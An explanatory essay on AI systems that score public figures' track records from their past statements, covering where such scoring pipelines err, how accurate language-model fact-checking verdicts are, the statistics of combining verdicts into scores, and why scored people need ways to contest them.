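# The Right to Contest AI Scores of People's Public Statements

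## What AI track-record scoring is and what it means to contest a score

In AI track-record scoring, an AI system collects a person's public statements, judges each one, and combines the judgments into a rating of how reliable that person has been. The rating is a track-record score, and the judgment on a single statement, such as accurate, false, kept or broken, is a verdict. Contesting a score or verdict means arguing that it is wrong and getting someone to review it and, if it is wrong, change it.

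Human analysts already produce ratings much like these. Ad Fontes Media, an American company, publishes a chart that places news sources by reliability and political bias. *News Influencers Are a Popular Source of Information*, by the company's founder, Vanessa Otero, lists eighteen individuals on the chart, including the podcaster Joe Rogan, the historian Heather Cox Richardson and the broadcaster Megyn Kelly. Any of them can look up their rating. They might think the analysts mistook a joke for a factual claim or sampled a bad week, but the rating is still public, and people who don't know their work may rely on it.

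Here, Ad Fontes is the scorer, the person or organisation that runs the scoring and issues the score. The commentator is the scored person, who usually never asked for a score. A score user is anyone who relies on the score, such as a reader deciding whether to believe a story, an employer or a government agency.

Scorers have started rating individuals because audiences have turned to individuals for news. Around a quarter of Americans regularly pay attention to news creators or influencers, according to the Reuters Institute's 2025 country report, *United States*. AllSides, another rating company, has charted 70 people who each have more than a million followers on X, though it rates their political leaning, not their accuracy.

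### From scorecards to software

Fact-checkers were the first to grade public statements in bulk. PolitiFact, a non-profit newsroom, gives each claim it checks one of six labels, from true down to the most misleading, and tallies the labels for each politician. Glenn Kessler (2026) recalls handing out "Pinocchios" to politicians for nearly 15 years in *We're Putting Our Reputations on the Line*. Researchers who build automatic fact-checkers now often treat PolitiFact's labels as the right answers and test their software against them. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) does this with 1,165 claims.

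In his first large study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored forecasts by some 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, all anonymous volunteers, according to the online magazine Cato Unbound. People often summarise the result by comparing the experts to a dart-throwing chimp. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, Tetlock also found a small group who did a little better than chance. Between 2011 and 2015 the United States intelligence community funded a series of forecasting tournaments, and Tetlock called the best of the volunteers who entered "superforecasters".

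Famous pundits had not volunteered, and they seldom said anything that could be scored. In *Forecasting tournaments* (2014), Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that it is hard to falsify a prediction that, all else equal, something "might happen". In *A Short Course in Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock granted that this vagueness was rational, because events can be surprising and pundits who want to keep the trust of like-minded followers have good reason to leave room for surprises.

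Tetlock (2015), in *Revolutionizing the Assessment of Alpha-Pundits*, proposed that when pundits gave no numbers, politically balanced panels of readers should infer the probability they most plausibly meant. He tried this on essays by Paul Krugman, Tom Friedman, Peggy Noonan and Larry Summers, the former Treasury Secretary. Summers had written that risks "tilt heavily" toward inflation below official targets. The panel read this as a probability of anywhere from 70 to 99 percent and settled on 85. Superforecasters, asked the same question, said 72. Some phrases allowed a much wider range of readings, such as "distinct possibility", which could mean anything from 20 to 80 percent. Tetlock's team would publish the panel's estimates and invite the pundits to correct any they thought mistaken. This was an early way to contest a score, but it covered only what a pundit had meant, and Tetlock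 did not specify who would decide if the pundit and the panel still disagreed.

In May 2018, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, was annoyed by press coverage of Tesla and announced on Twitter a site where the public could "rate the core truth of any article" and follow a credibility score for each journalist, editor and publication. He considered calling it Pravda, as Fiegerman (2018) reported for CNN in *Elon Musk Wants to Rate Journalists. He'd Call His Site 'Pravda'*. Firstpost's *Elon Musk is angry at the media* (2018) reports that 88 percent of the 583,000 votes in his Twitter poll favoured the plan. A public vote on a journalist may measure little except who dislikes the journalist, but a score can affect the person scored even if few readers look at it. Live Science's *SpaceX's Elon Musk Proposes Media Company That Rates Journalists* quotes Musk's remark that the journalists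 and editors would care about the scores even if some of the public ignored them.

Others kept score by hand. *Track records for those who have made lots of predictions*, a list on the blog Cold Takes, includes a record for the commentator Scott Adams. The blogger calls Adams's record "really bad" but warns that it is not fully reliable because someone other than Adams compiled it.

Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might prepare for advanced AI, gave the idea its present form in December 2025. The group's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes "reliability tracking", a browser widget that rates public figures on their past factual claims, predictions and promises, attaches health warnings to the unreliable ones, and lets users inspect the evaluations and adjust the method. Language models would do the judging, and Forethought guesses that assessing one person's record would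 cost between cents and hundreds of dollars. Tetlock needed a panel of readers for every ambiguous sentence, so he could score only people whose opinions already influenced governments. If Forethought's guess is right, a scorer could also cover local reporters, academics, and anyone else who posts often.

Small versions of AI track-record scoring exist. According to its Product Hunt page, where it has five followers, *Calibrated* offers a leaderboard of economists, investors and public figures. The software matches each prediction to a live betting market on the same event and scores it when the market settles. *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* (Parmar, 2026) reports that Objection, a service that used AI to judge disputed journalism, had gone dark by June 2026.

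### Why anyone would want such scores

The argument for scoring starts with pundits who make bold, wrong predictions and go on to make new ones, and politicians who promise what they cannot deliver and count on voters to forget. Forethought describes this as a broken feedback loop, which a visible record could repair by rewarding accuracy. An article on the political science site Good Authority makes a related point about power. We know more about the accuracy of Bill Flack, a superforecaster and retired irrigation specialist from Nebraska, than about that of the columnists Paul Krugman and Bret Stephens, who have millions more readers.

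There is some evidence that audiences reward confidence more than accuracy. Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, gathered over a billion tweets around the 2012 baseball playoffs and used software to identify 1.6 million predictions. They classified predictions with strong verbs ("the bears will destroy the dogs") as confident and those with mild verbs ("beat") as not confident. They then estimated how accuracy and confidence each related to an account's number of followers, controlling for factors such as the account's age. For professional pundits, predicting every game correctly was associated with about 3.5 percent more followers, and consistent confidence with almost 17 percent more. For amateurs, the figures were 7 percent and almost 20 percent. One baseball postseason is a narrow basis for conclusions about economics columnists, though baseball predictions do have the advantage of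 being clearly right or wrong.

The stakes are clearer in finance. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) examined 72 million posts by more than 29,000 people who gave stock tips on the platform StockTwits. It estimated that 28 percent of them had skill. Another 55 percent had negative skill, meaning that following their advice earned about 2.3 percent a month less than the risk of the investments would warrant. The skilled tipsters had fewer followers than the rest.

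Kakhbod and colleagues think a published score could change that. In simulations with their own model, they find that a platform that tracked quality might steer new followers toward better advisers. This is in some tension with another of their findings, that users could already have told skilled advisers from unskilled ones, imperfectly, by how often they posted and what sort of stocks they recommended, but mostly did not. A score beside a name is easier to use than those clues, so perhaps more people would use it. Forethought itself counts getting people to care among the bigger challenges. It is less worried that a score would reward dull statements and the deletion of old ones, because it thinks a scorer could probably handle this by also tracking who makes interesting claims and who deletes things.

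Who gets a score also matters. The forum post *Whose track record of AI predictions would you like to see* asked for suggestions, and one reader suggested Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, as the obvious choice. The reader admitted wanting this only because Marcus disagreed with them and would probably look bad. Choosing people to score for that reason would be a form of attack even if every verdict were correct.

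None of this defeats the case for scoring, which seems strong to me when the public figure has real influence and the statements can be checked. But it means the benefits depend on the scores being right and on people believing that they are.

### Explaining, contesting, recourse and reply

A scored person who objects can get several kinds of response, which are easy to confuse. In the example of Summers's sentence about inflation, suppose that inflation had come in above target. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. With the panel's reading of 85 percent, Summers would score 0.85² = 0.72. A reading of 70 percent would give him 0.49, and 99 percent would give him 0.98.

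To explain the score, the scorer would show Summers the sentence, the panel's range, the midpoint and the outcome. He would then know where the 0.72 came from, but the explanation would not change it. To contest the score, he would argue that he had meant 70 percent, and somebody with the power to change the number would have to consider the argument. His first request that the scorer recheck the entry is a dispute, and a second review by someone else after he loses is an appeal. Recourse is advice on how to do better next time, such as "state a probability", assuming the 0.72 is correct. Summers could also reply publicly with a column about how the panel had misread him, but most readers of the score probably would not see it.

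Explanation will be the easiest of these for scorers to offer, since a language model can write a reason for every verdict, but the reasons may be poor. *GenAI vs. Human Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that models could rate politicians' content accurately while giving flawed reasons. In 45 cases the reasons concerned opinion, and the models tended to rate content lower for expressing one. A senator who read such an explanation would know what to object to, but she would still need someone to hear her objection.

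Some scores are hard to contest. *Tracking expert influential predictions about AI*, a proposal for a public site of experts' records, suggests that the site could handle imprecise predictions by "just giving vibes" about whether the expert got it right, with a flag for uncertainty. That approach is candid, but it gives the expert little to rebut.

Other errors are easy to establish once someone checks. World Monitor (2026), which runs an automated scorecard for forecasts, reported in October that an audit had found several. The system had recorded some outcomes without reading the data that decided them, counted some forecasts more than once, and scored others at a probability different from the one first published. A forecaster with a copy of the record could have spotted any of these errors.

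### Three uses of a score

How much a scored person can fairly demand depends on how people use the score. The simplest use is commentary, where a scorer publishes a rating, as a critic publishes a review, and readers judge it for themselves.

A score can also influence decisions about the person scored. Ad Fontes Media's *Know the Reliability and Bias of the News* lists two advertising-technology companies, The Trade Desk and PubMatic, among the company's enterprise customers and partners, so the ratings that readers consult for free also have a market among businesses that help decide where advertising money goes. NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* score more than 35,000 news sources from 0 to 100, and the company supplies them to advertisers, technology platforms and AI developers. *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models* (Sibarium 2026), a hostile account in a conservative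 outlet, reports that NewsGuard first sold its data to advertisers and began offering it to AI companies in February 2023. NewsGuard rates outlets, but when an outlet is one person, its score is nearly a score for that person. Forethought suggests a version of track-record scoring for use inside companies, to help bosses learn whose predictions are worth listening to, and an employee could lose a promotion because of such a score.

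A government agency might also consult a score when it hands out press passes, hires an adviser or decides whose evidence to trust. The intelligence community's tournaments were a mild case, since the forecasters had signed up to be graded. An agency that acted on scores of people who had not signed up would be rewarding or penalising them for what they had said, using powers that no newspaper or advertiser has.

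A score can be reused, unchanged, for a new purpose. A rating that starts as commentary may end up in an advertiser's software or an official's file, and the person scored may never find out.

Scorers are aware that they can do harm. *FACTors* (2025) computed credibility scores for fact-checking organisations but removed their names, explaining that the scores were an example and not a judgement on anyone. Forethought considers how a scorer can avoid being sued, and says it probably helps to publish the method and make clear that the scores are only its output. Yet reliability scores without names are useless to a reader who wants to know whom to believe, and free societies have good reason to protect named scores as speech about how public figures conduct themselves. If a senator could force a fact-checker to withdraw a "false" label merely by disputing it, the right to contest would become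 a way to silence critics. But a freelance reporter may lose work over a mistake that would take five minutes to correct if she cannot get anyone to look at a "false" label that the software attached to her quotation of somebody else's words.

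## How a system judges past statements, and where it errs

To judge a person's past statements, software has to find them, confirm that the person made them, pick out checkable claims, classify those claims, look for evidence and choose a label for each. Forethought divides the work into four steps. The software compiles a database of the person's public statements. It then samples specific claims, dates them, and sorts them into factual claims, predictions and promises. A language model checks whether factual claims agree with primary sources, whether predictions agree with what happened later, and whether the person kept their promises in reasonable time. Finally, the software combines the results into a rating for each kind of claim. Forethought expects some inaccuracy but thinks builders could very likely reduce it enough to make the ratings informative.

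A working prototype called truth-bot does the narrower job of checking political speeches. Its website publishes the method and the full instructions for the models that give the verdicts. Because it starts from a speech by a known speaker, it has little to collect or attribute. Its claim types include statistics, historical claims and personal anecdotes, but not predictions or promises.

The case of Ruth Miller, a hypothetical housing economist who writes a newspaper column, posts on X and appears on podcasts, shows where such systems go wrong.

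### Collecting statements and attributing them

Software can collect more statements than any newsroom could by hand. Tools from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, process about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday from news sites, live television, podcasts and social media. Full Fact uses them to find claims, which human fact-checkers then judge. Forethought thinks a scorer might look at hundreds to tens of thousands of claims for one person's record, sampling when there are many.

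The sample of statements can be skewed before a model judges any of them. Archives of fact-checks are one source of skew, because fact-checkers mostly write about claims they suspect. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a count in which only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles, and 29 percent of those by the fact-checking site Snopes, ended in "true" or "mostly true". A scorer that took Miller's statements from such an archive would collect her doubtful ones and miss years of dull, correct ones.

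Forethought's idea of tracking who deletes things may be harder to apply fairly, as Wack and Warren's data suggest. They collected posts on X that users had asked Grok, the platform's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026. By August, 11.5 percent were gone, though ordinary posts may last longer, since someone had doubted every post in this sample. That figure combines posts that users deleted or made private with posts that X removed. A deletion tally built this way would treat a woman who locked her account to escape harassment like one who was hiding a bad forecast. Even a real deletion is ambiguous, since taking down a false post is roughly what one would want its author to do.

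A scorer could tell some of these cases apart by saving every post as it appeared and checking later what, if anything, replaced it. The scorer might then hold the only copy of a vanished post, and Miller would need to see that copy to check the verdict. Scorers that start saving posts later will have gaps in their records. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann et al., 2026), a test of automated fact-checking, discarded 52.8 percent of the fact-checks at one stage because it could not retrieve a usable copy of the original post.

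A system can also attribute words to the wrong person. It may confuse Ruth Miller with another Ruth Miller who is running for the city council and posts about rents every day. With podcasts, the software has to work out who is speaking, and it can record a host's guess about interest rates as the guest's. Some quotations are made up. PolitiFact found no evidence that Kamala Harris had called American churches "propaganda centers", or that Marjorie Taylor Greene had said the Bible was written in English because Jesus loves the United States most. When Abels (2023), in *Can ChatGPT fact-check?*, put both quotations to ChatGPT, the chatbot found no record of either. It called the Harris quotation categorically false and refused to rate the Greene quotation. A system that accepted such a quotation could lower a politician's score for words someone else made up.

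### Extracting and sorting claims

Full Fact's tools split text into sentences and look for the checkable part of each one. This can easily lose context. Suppose Miller writes, "Some landlords say the city built no homes last year. They are wrong." If the software keeps only the claim about homes, her record will include a false statement that she explicitly rejected.

In truth-bot, a model sorts every sentence into check-worthy claims, opinions and unimportant remarks. Each report links to a page that lists the excluded sentences with reasons, which readers can use to check whether the software mistook an opinion for a fact. But the system judges each claim independently, and according to its documentation, it may rate a repeated line differently from one speech to the next.

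A system can also misjudge irony. In a year when building has collapsed, Miller posts: "Another triumphant year for construction." A model that reads this literally will find the figures and mark her wrong. Rothermel and colleagues leave satire as an open problem. Their method usually counts it as inaccurate, although they accept that its humorous intent might justify the opposite. Estimates of how much of a body of text is serious are also unreliable. Wack and Warren had a small Claude model sort the requests to Grok, and it classed 24.4 percent as rhetorical or as containing no question. Two earlier studies of such requests had put humour at roughly 5 and 10 percent, though they were not counting quite the same thing.

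Some literal reading is deliberate. Under the instructions for truth-bot's models, an absolute claim such as "we ended X" is false if X continues, even if there is much less of it. That standard seems defensible for a president's speech, because speechwriters choose the word "ended" with care. But if Miller said on a podcast that nobody can afford to live in the city any more, few listeners would take her literally.

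Sorting claims by kind matters because each kind is tested differently. But *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) points out that it is not always clear whether a remark is a prediction or an off-hand speculation. Promises can be just as hard to identify. If someone says "I hope to publish the data by June" and doesn't, a model looking for promises may record a broken promise in July, although the speaker only expressed a hope. Systems also differ in which claims they keep. Full Fact's software filters out predictions because nobody can verify them when they are made, while Forethought's would keep them to check later.

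Forethought's best guess for how to score a vague claim is to take a weighted average of its scores under each plausible interpretation. Suppose Miller tells an interviewer in January that rents will come down "soon", and rents rise until the autumn and then fall. A scorer might give a weight of 0.5 to the reading "within six months", 0.3 to "within a year" and 0.2 to "within two years". Her claim was wrong on the six-month reading and right on the longer ones, so it scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5. If the scorer had given the six-month reading a weight of 0.7, the claim would score 0.3.

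Averaging across readings is better than silently picking one, because the scorer has to write down the readings and weights, and Miller can object to a particular number. But if she meant a year, she gets half marks for a correct prediction, and if she meant six months, she gets half marks for a wrong one. The weights are also guesses: Tetlock's panel of readers could not agree on Summers's "tilt heavily" to within 29 percentage points. Averaging may also reward vagueness, since a sentence without a date has more readings on which it comes true. A forecaster whose precise predictions usually fail could score better by leaving out the dates. Where the verdict depends on the reading, it might be fairer to give none, though this would leave many pundits with very little to score.

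### Finding evidence

A factual claim should be judged on the evidence available when the person spoke, and a prediction on evidence from afterward. If Miller said in 2024 that the city had built 4,000 homes the year before, and a revision in 2025 cut the figure to 3,400, she had quoted the best number available. A system that ignores dates will find the revised figure and judge her wrong. truth-bot avoids this by limiting its searches to the period of the claim, so that a 2026 article cannot decide a claim from 2022. But the same limit would exclude any evidence of whether a prediction came true, so if the sorting step mistakes a prediction for a factual claim, the system will search the wrong years.

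Truth-bot's documentation justifies its rule on the grounds that a claim that was true when spoken does not become false because the world later changed. This reasoning plainly holds when the world has changed, but less obviously when only our knowledge of it has improved. If documents leaked in 2026 prove that an official's 2022 statement was false all along, evidence from 2022 will still support the statement. Whether the official should lose marks depends on whether the score is meant to measure the truth of the statement or the official's care in making it, and a scorer ought to decide that before it starts.

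The search can also miss evidence. Truth-bot bases each verdict on at most ten items of evidence and labels a claim "unverifiable" if its search doesn't find enough. It gives private anecdotes with no public record a separate label, which avoids the suspicion that "unverifiable" might cast on the speaker. Systems can also easily get dates wrong, even when the evidence is available. The Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI system that wrote notes for X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme and misdated footage of the "No Kings" protests. The system later posted a correction with a screenshot of its mistaken note.

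Someone also has to rank the sources. Truth-bot ranks official statistics first, then the wire services, then established newspapers and academic work. An agency's press releases rank last and cannot decide a verdict. This order is sensible for most claims about unemployment or crime, but if Miller claims that the housing department miscounts new homes, it gives the most weight to the department's own count.

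### Disputed questions

Miller says that rent control has made the city's housing shortage worse. Economists disagree about this, but if a search turns up three articles on one side, a model will tend to give a confident verdict. Forethought suggests that on controversial subjects, a scorer could let users choose which sources they trust or mark the claim as controversial.

Letting users choose would mean that Miller's statement was scored true for one reader and false for another, and she could not contest a score that differs between readers. People could also easily build a version that confirms what they already think of her. Marking the claim as controversial seems better, because it avoids labeling a claim "false" while the question is still open. But the scorer could then also be wrong about which claims are controversial. Flat-earthers dispute the shape of the planet, so the scorer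 needs some test of whether a disagreement is serious, and politicians will have a strong incentive to argue that disagreement over their own claims is serious.

The choice of labels can matter as much as the evidence. An earlier version of the prototype, described in truth-bot (2026), let readers choose whether "exaggerated" claims fell on the true side or the false side. A politician who exaggerated habitually but seldom invented anything would have looked mostly honest under the lenient setting and mostly dishonest under the strict one. The newer version has dropped both the choice and the "exaggerated" label. Its models now have to decide between "misleading" and "false", which its documentation calls the hardest cases.

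### How accurate the verdicts are

In 2023, Abels gave ChatGPT 40 claims that PolitiFact had already checked, and it gave the same rating half the time. For example, it wrongly rejected the claim that George Washington had ordered smallpox vaccinations for his troops, which PolitiFact had rated mostly true. Vaccines did not yet exist, but Washington had ordered the older form of inoculation.

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger version of this test in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*. They asked 15 models to assign PolitiFact's six labels to more than 6,000 claims and scored the results by macro F1, which counts all six labels equally. A model scores well on a label if it finds the claims that deserve it without applying it to others, and a perfect score is 1. Standard models working from memory scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3,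 and models with extended reasoning did only slightly better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but Google's models did worse with search. GPT-4o reached 0.90 when given summaries of PolitiFact's own articles.

DeVerna and colleagues conclude that the models can reason well enough and mainly lack the right information. But each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the nine articles retrieved included the right one in 98 percent of cases, so the 0.90 mostly shows that a model can look up a ruling someone else has made. A model could not do this for most of Ruth Miller's statements, because nobody has fact-checked them.

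Rothermel and colleagues offer a fairer test of that situation. They used 1,000 claims from the first quarter of 2026, too recent to be in the models' training data, and excluded evidence published after each claim, including the fact-checkers' own articles. Half the claims were accurate. Fact-checkers publish few checks of accurate claims, so the researchers had to create most of these by having models correct false ones. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference answer. In the three-way test, a claim could be acceptable, faulty or undecidable. The seven-way test divided the same scale more finely.

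| Model | Three-way, no search | Three-way, with search | Seven-way, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.2 | 89.6 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.1 | 82.9 | 61.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.0 | 77.1 | 22.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.2 | 50.2 | 22.0 |

At 90 percent accuracy, a scorer with 300 verdicts on Miller would get about 30 wrong. Stronger models released since would probably make fewer mistakes. But a scorer judging tens of thousands of claims has a reason to choose a cheap model, and the table suggests that the choice of model greatly affects accuracy.

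The direction of the errors also matters, because calling a true statement false harms the scored person more than leaving a false one undecided. Rothermel and colleagues found that many models leaned toward calling claims faulty. With search, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average squared error, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.643 on accurate claims and 0.132 on faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no such lean. *LiveFact (2026)* found a different weakness in GPT-5.2. It tested the model on 1,390 false claims from November 2025 and gave it evidence that contradicted them. The model called 83 percent of the claims fake and three of them real, and left nearly all the rest undecided. *LiveFact* attributes this to excessive caution, particularly about sensitive geopolitical news. Because all the claims in this analysis were false, it cannot show how often the model would have called a true one fake.

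Human fact-checkers do not always agree with each other either. *@Grok Is This True?* compared the verdicts of two bots on X, Grok and Perplexity, with those of human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, but the fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64 percent of the time. Wack and Warren cite a later result from the same line of research, on 188 posts, in which Grok-3 agreed with the fact-checkers 57.9 percent of the time and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 percent of the time. By that standard the model did about as well as a professional, but the disagreement among professionals gives reason to doubt that every statement has one correct label.

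Predictions may be easier to judge if they are clear. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write 1,499 questions about future events and later determine the answers by searching the web. A human forecaster checked 100 of the answers and found four errors. The agents got the outcome wrong in two cases and answered a question they should have thrown out in the other two. Few remarks on a podcast would be as clear or as easy to judge as these questions, though. The agents drafted more than 14,000, removed duplicates, and kept only those that other agents gave the highest possible ratings for quality, clarity and ease of resolution.

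The evidence on whether some people face more errors than others is patchy. Of the models Rothermel and colleagues tested, only GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 did noticeably worse on claims that were not in English. Almost every model did worst on claims with videos, so people who mostly speak on camera may face more errors. *@Grok Is This True?* found that both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate, as professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters had done in earlier work. This difference in verdicts could reflect what people posted, bias in the bots, or both. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often the bots err on each side's posts, using answers that both sides accept, and such answers are scarce. There is some reason to check, since DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models mostly cited sources with high credibility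 ratings but favored left-leaning ones. The prototype truth-bot does not tell its models who the speaker is, although the statement itself may reveal it, and its documentation says that a bias common to all its models would go unnoticed.

A system may also give a correct verdict with reasoning that a human would not have used. *Beyond Verdicts (2026)* tested three models on ten recent false claims, mainly to check that they were not relying on memory. All three recognised most of the claims as false, but 64.7 percent of GPT-5's reasoning matched that of human fact-checkers, compared with 11.8 percent for Qwen3-32B. Although ten claims is a very small sample, a person who rebuts the stated reason for a verdict may find that the verdict stands for some other reason.

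These accuracy tests all start with a claim that somebody has already extracted, and most don't check whether a system confuses people who share a name or misreads clipped quotations. A whole scoring system therefore probably has a higher error rate. If each of the six steps from collection to verdict were correct 97 percent of the time, and errors were independent, only 83 percent of claims (0.97⁶) would get through without a mistake.

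### Errors of record, evidence and interpretation

A person contesting a verdict needs to know which kind of mistake it contains, because the remedy differs. Errors of record are mistakes about what she said, such as attributing the other Ruth Miller's posts to her, inventing a quotation, getting a date wrong, or cutting a sentence off from the words that disowned it. To challenge one, she needs the original post or recording. A reviewer who knows nothing about housing can compare it with the scorer's entry, often in a few minutes.

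Errors of evidence concern whether the statement was true. They include the revised building figures, a decisive source that the search missed, and a disputed question that the scorer settled by reading one side. Miller must produce a better source and explain why it should count for more, and the reviewer must be able to weigh it. This takes longer. Even for Bosse and colleagues' clean questions, the human checker, helped by AI, took an average of 13 minutes each.

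Errors of interpretation concern what Miller meant, as with the ironic post, the exaggeration about nobody affording the city, "soon", and the hope that the software classified as a promise. No document settles these. Miller can say what she meant, but she has an interest in the most favorable reading, so a reviewer would do better to look at the rest of the episode, or at what she said elsewhere that week. Often the fair result will be to withdraw the verdict, since a statement whose meaning nobody can establish should not be rated either true or false.

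Checking the record first can prevent wasted effort. Otherwise Miller could spend a week gathering statistics to defend the claim that the city built no homes, when she only needed to show the reviewer her next sentence.

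## How many verdicts become one score

Suppose a scorer draws 40 of Ruth Miller's statements at random and its model judges 28 of them accurate. The simplest score is the share judged accurate, 70 percent. Each verdict is worth 2.5 points, so if Miller gets one "false" verdict overturned, her score rises to 72.5. But the score also depends on which statements the scorer drew and how often its model errs. Miller could have a good complaint about either even if she accepts most of the 40 verdicts.

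### The range around a score

A different 40 statements would probably have given a different share. Statisticians express this with an interval, a range of true rates that the sample does not rule out. A standard choice for shares is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of statements, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. With p = 0.7 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 55 to 82 percent. With 280 accurate statements out of 400, it would run from 65 to 74 percent. A rival with 24 accurate statements out of 40 scores 60 percent, with an interval from 45 to 74 percent, so a leaderboard that places Miller above him does so because of a difference of four statements.

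Small samples distort the top and bottom of a leaderboard most. Someone with five accurate statements out of five scores 100 percent and ranks above someone with 180 out of 200, although the confidence interval starts at 57 percent for the first person and 85 percent for the second. A scorer could rank people by the lower end of the interval, but then newcomers would look unreliable merely because they were new. It seems fairer to withhold a score until a person has perhaps 100 verdicts, though that would exclude many of the people cheap AI judging is supposed to cover.

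### Correcting for the model's errors

The Wilson interval treats every verdict as right. Suppose instead that the model accepts 95 percent of accurate statements and wrongly accepts 15 percent of false ones. Call these rates a and f, and call Miller's true accuracy t. On average her score will be

score = a × t + f × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (score − f) / (a − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges. For Miller it gives (0.70 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15), or about 69 percent, which is close to her raw score of 70 percent because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. But the model may do worse on housing than on other subjects. If it accepts only 80 percent of accurate statements about housing, the correction gives (0.70 − 0.15)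 / (0.80 − 0.15), or about 85 percent.

The table uses the interval that Lee and colleagues propose, which accounts for both the small sample and uncertainty about the model's error rates. The calculation assumes that people have measured those error rates on 100 accurate and 100 false statements.

| What the model does | True accuracy implied by a score of 70% | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 70% | 55–82% |
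| Accepts 95% of accurate and 15% of false statements | 69% | 49–85% |
| Accepts 80% of accurate and 15% of false statements | 85% | 59–100% |

Errors also push scores toward the middle. With the rates in the second row, the expected score is 95 percent for a person who is never wrong and 15 percent for a person who is never right. The raw score is too high for anyone whose true accuracy is below 75 percent and too low for anyone above it. With the rates in the third row, that threshold falls to 43 percent, so nearly every competent housing economist would score below her true accuracy.

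People in different fields may therefore be ranked in the wrong order. A commentator whose true accuracy is 75 percent, on a subject the model judges well, can expect to score 75. Miller, whose true accuracy is 85 percent, can expect to score about 70.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal when AI models graded exam answers written by two other AI models. On biology questions, the gap between a and f for one grader, Mistral Large, was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for the other's. A gap of zero would mean that the grader could not tell right answers from wrong ones. When Fiedler applied error rates measured on one model's answers to both models, the corrected comparison in biology ranked them in the wrong order with high confidence. Exam answers differ greatly from newspaper columns, but a model could similarly be better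 at judging one commentator's plain sentences than another's asides.

So a scorer would have to measure error rates field by field, and perhaps for different styles of speaking. That takes human labour, so a scorer may be tempted to measure them only once. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of AI peer review, measured a classifier's error rates on 164 examples, applied them to 65,704 pairs, and listed constant error rates among its assumptions.

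### Forecasts that state a probability

The share of correct verdicts counts a forecast made with 55 percent confidence the same as one made with 95 percent. The Brier score accounts for confidence by squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. Suppose Miller gives an 80 percent chance that rents will fall by December, and they do. She scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. She also gives a 60 percent chance that the council will pass a zoning bill this year, and it doesn't, so she scores (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36. Her average is 0.20, slightly better than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50 percent to everything. If she had said 95 percent both times, her average would have been 0.45.

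The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If Miller thinks an event is 70 percent likely, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so, and it worsens to 0.25 if she says 90 percent and 0.30 if she says 100. But the score does not adjust for how hard events are to predict. A weather presenter in a desert can announce a 2 percent chance of rain every day and earn a nearly perfect score.

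Most public predictions lack a probability, and many lack a date. "Rents will come down soon" lacks both. A scorer could read a flat "will" as 100 percent, but then each forecast scores either 0 or 1, and the average is just the share that failed. It could also estimate the probability the speaker meant, as Tetlock's panel did for Summers, though the estimates may differ widely.

*What PolitiFact learned in 1,000 fact-checks of Donald Trump* (Sherman, Abels and colleagues, 2024) explains that when a statement is a prediction or is too vague to rate, PolitiFact may write an article about it without a rating, and the statement stays off the speaker's scorecard. A scorer that rates predictions can keep them separate from other claims, as Forethought would. This at least avoids adding a Brier score, where lower is better, to a share, where higher is better.

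### Which statements get checked

Miller's 40 statements were drawn at random, but a scorecard that tallies published fact-checks does not use a random sample. Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they doubt. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) adds that newsrooms drop some inquiries that are inconclusive or turn up nothing false, which further raises the share of false verdicts among published checks.

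The choice of which statements to check can change a score a lot. Suppose Miller made 1,000 checkable statements last year and 900 were accurate. A fact-checker publishes checks of 40 of the 100 false ones and 18 of the 900 accurate ones, chosen because they sounded odd. Her scorecard shows 18 accurate statements out of 58, or 31 percent, although every verdict on it is correct. To correct the score to 90 percent, a scorer would have to know what share of her accurate statements and what share of her false ones the fact-checker checked. Nobody knows those shares, because nobody has judged the unchecked statements.

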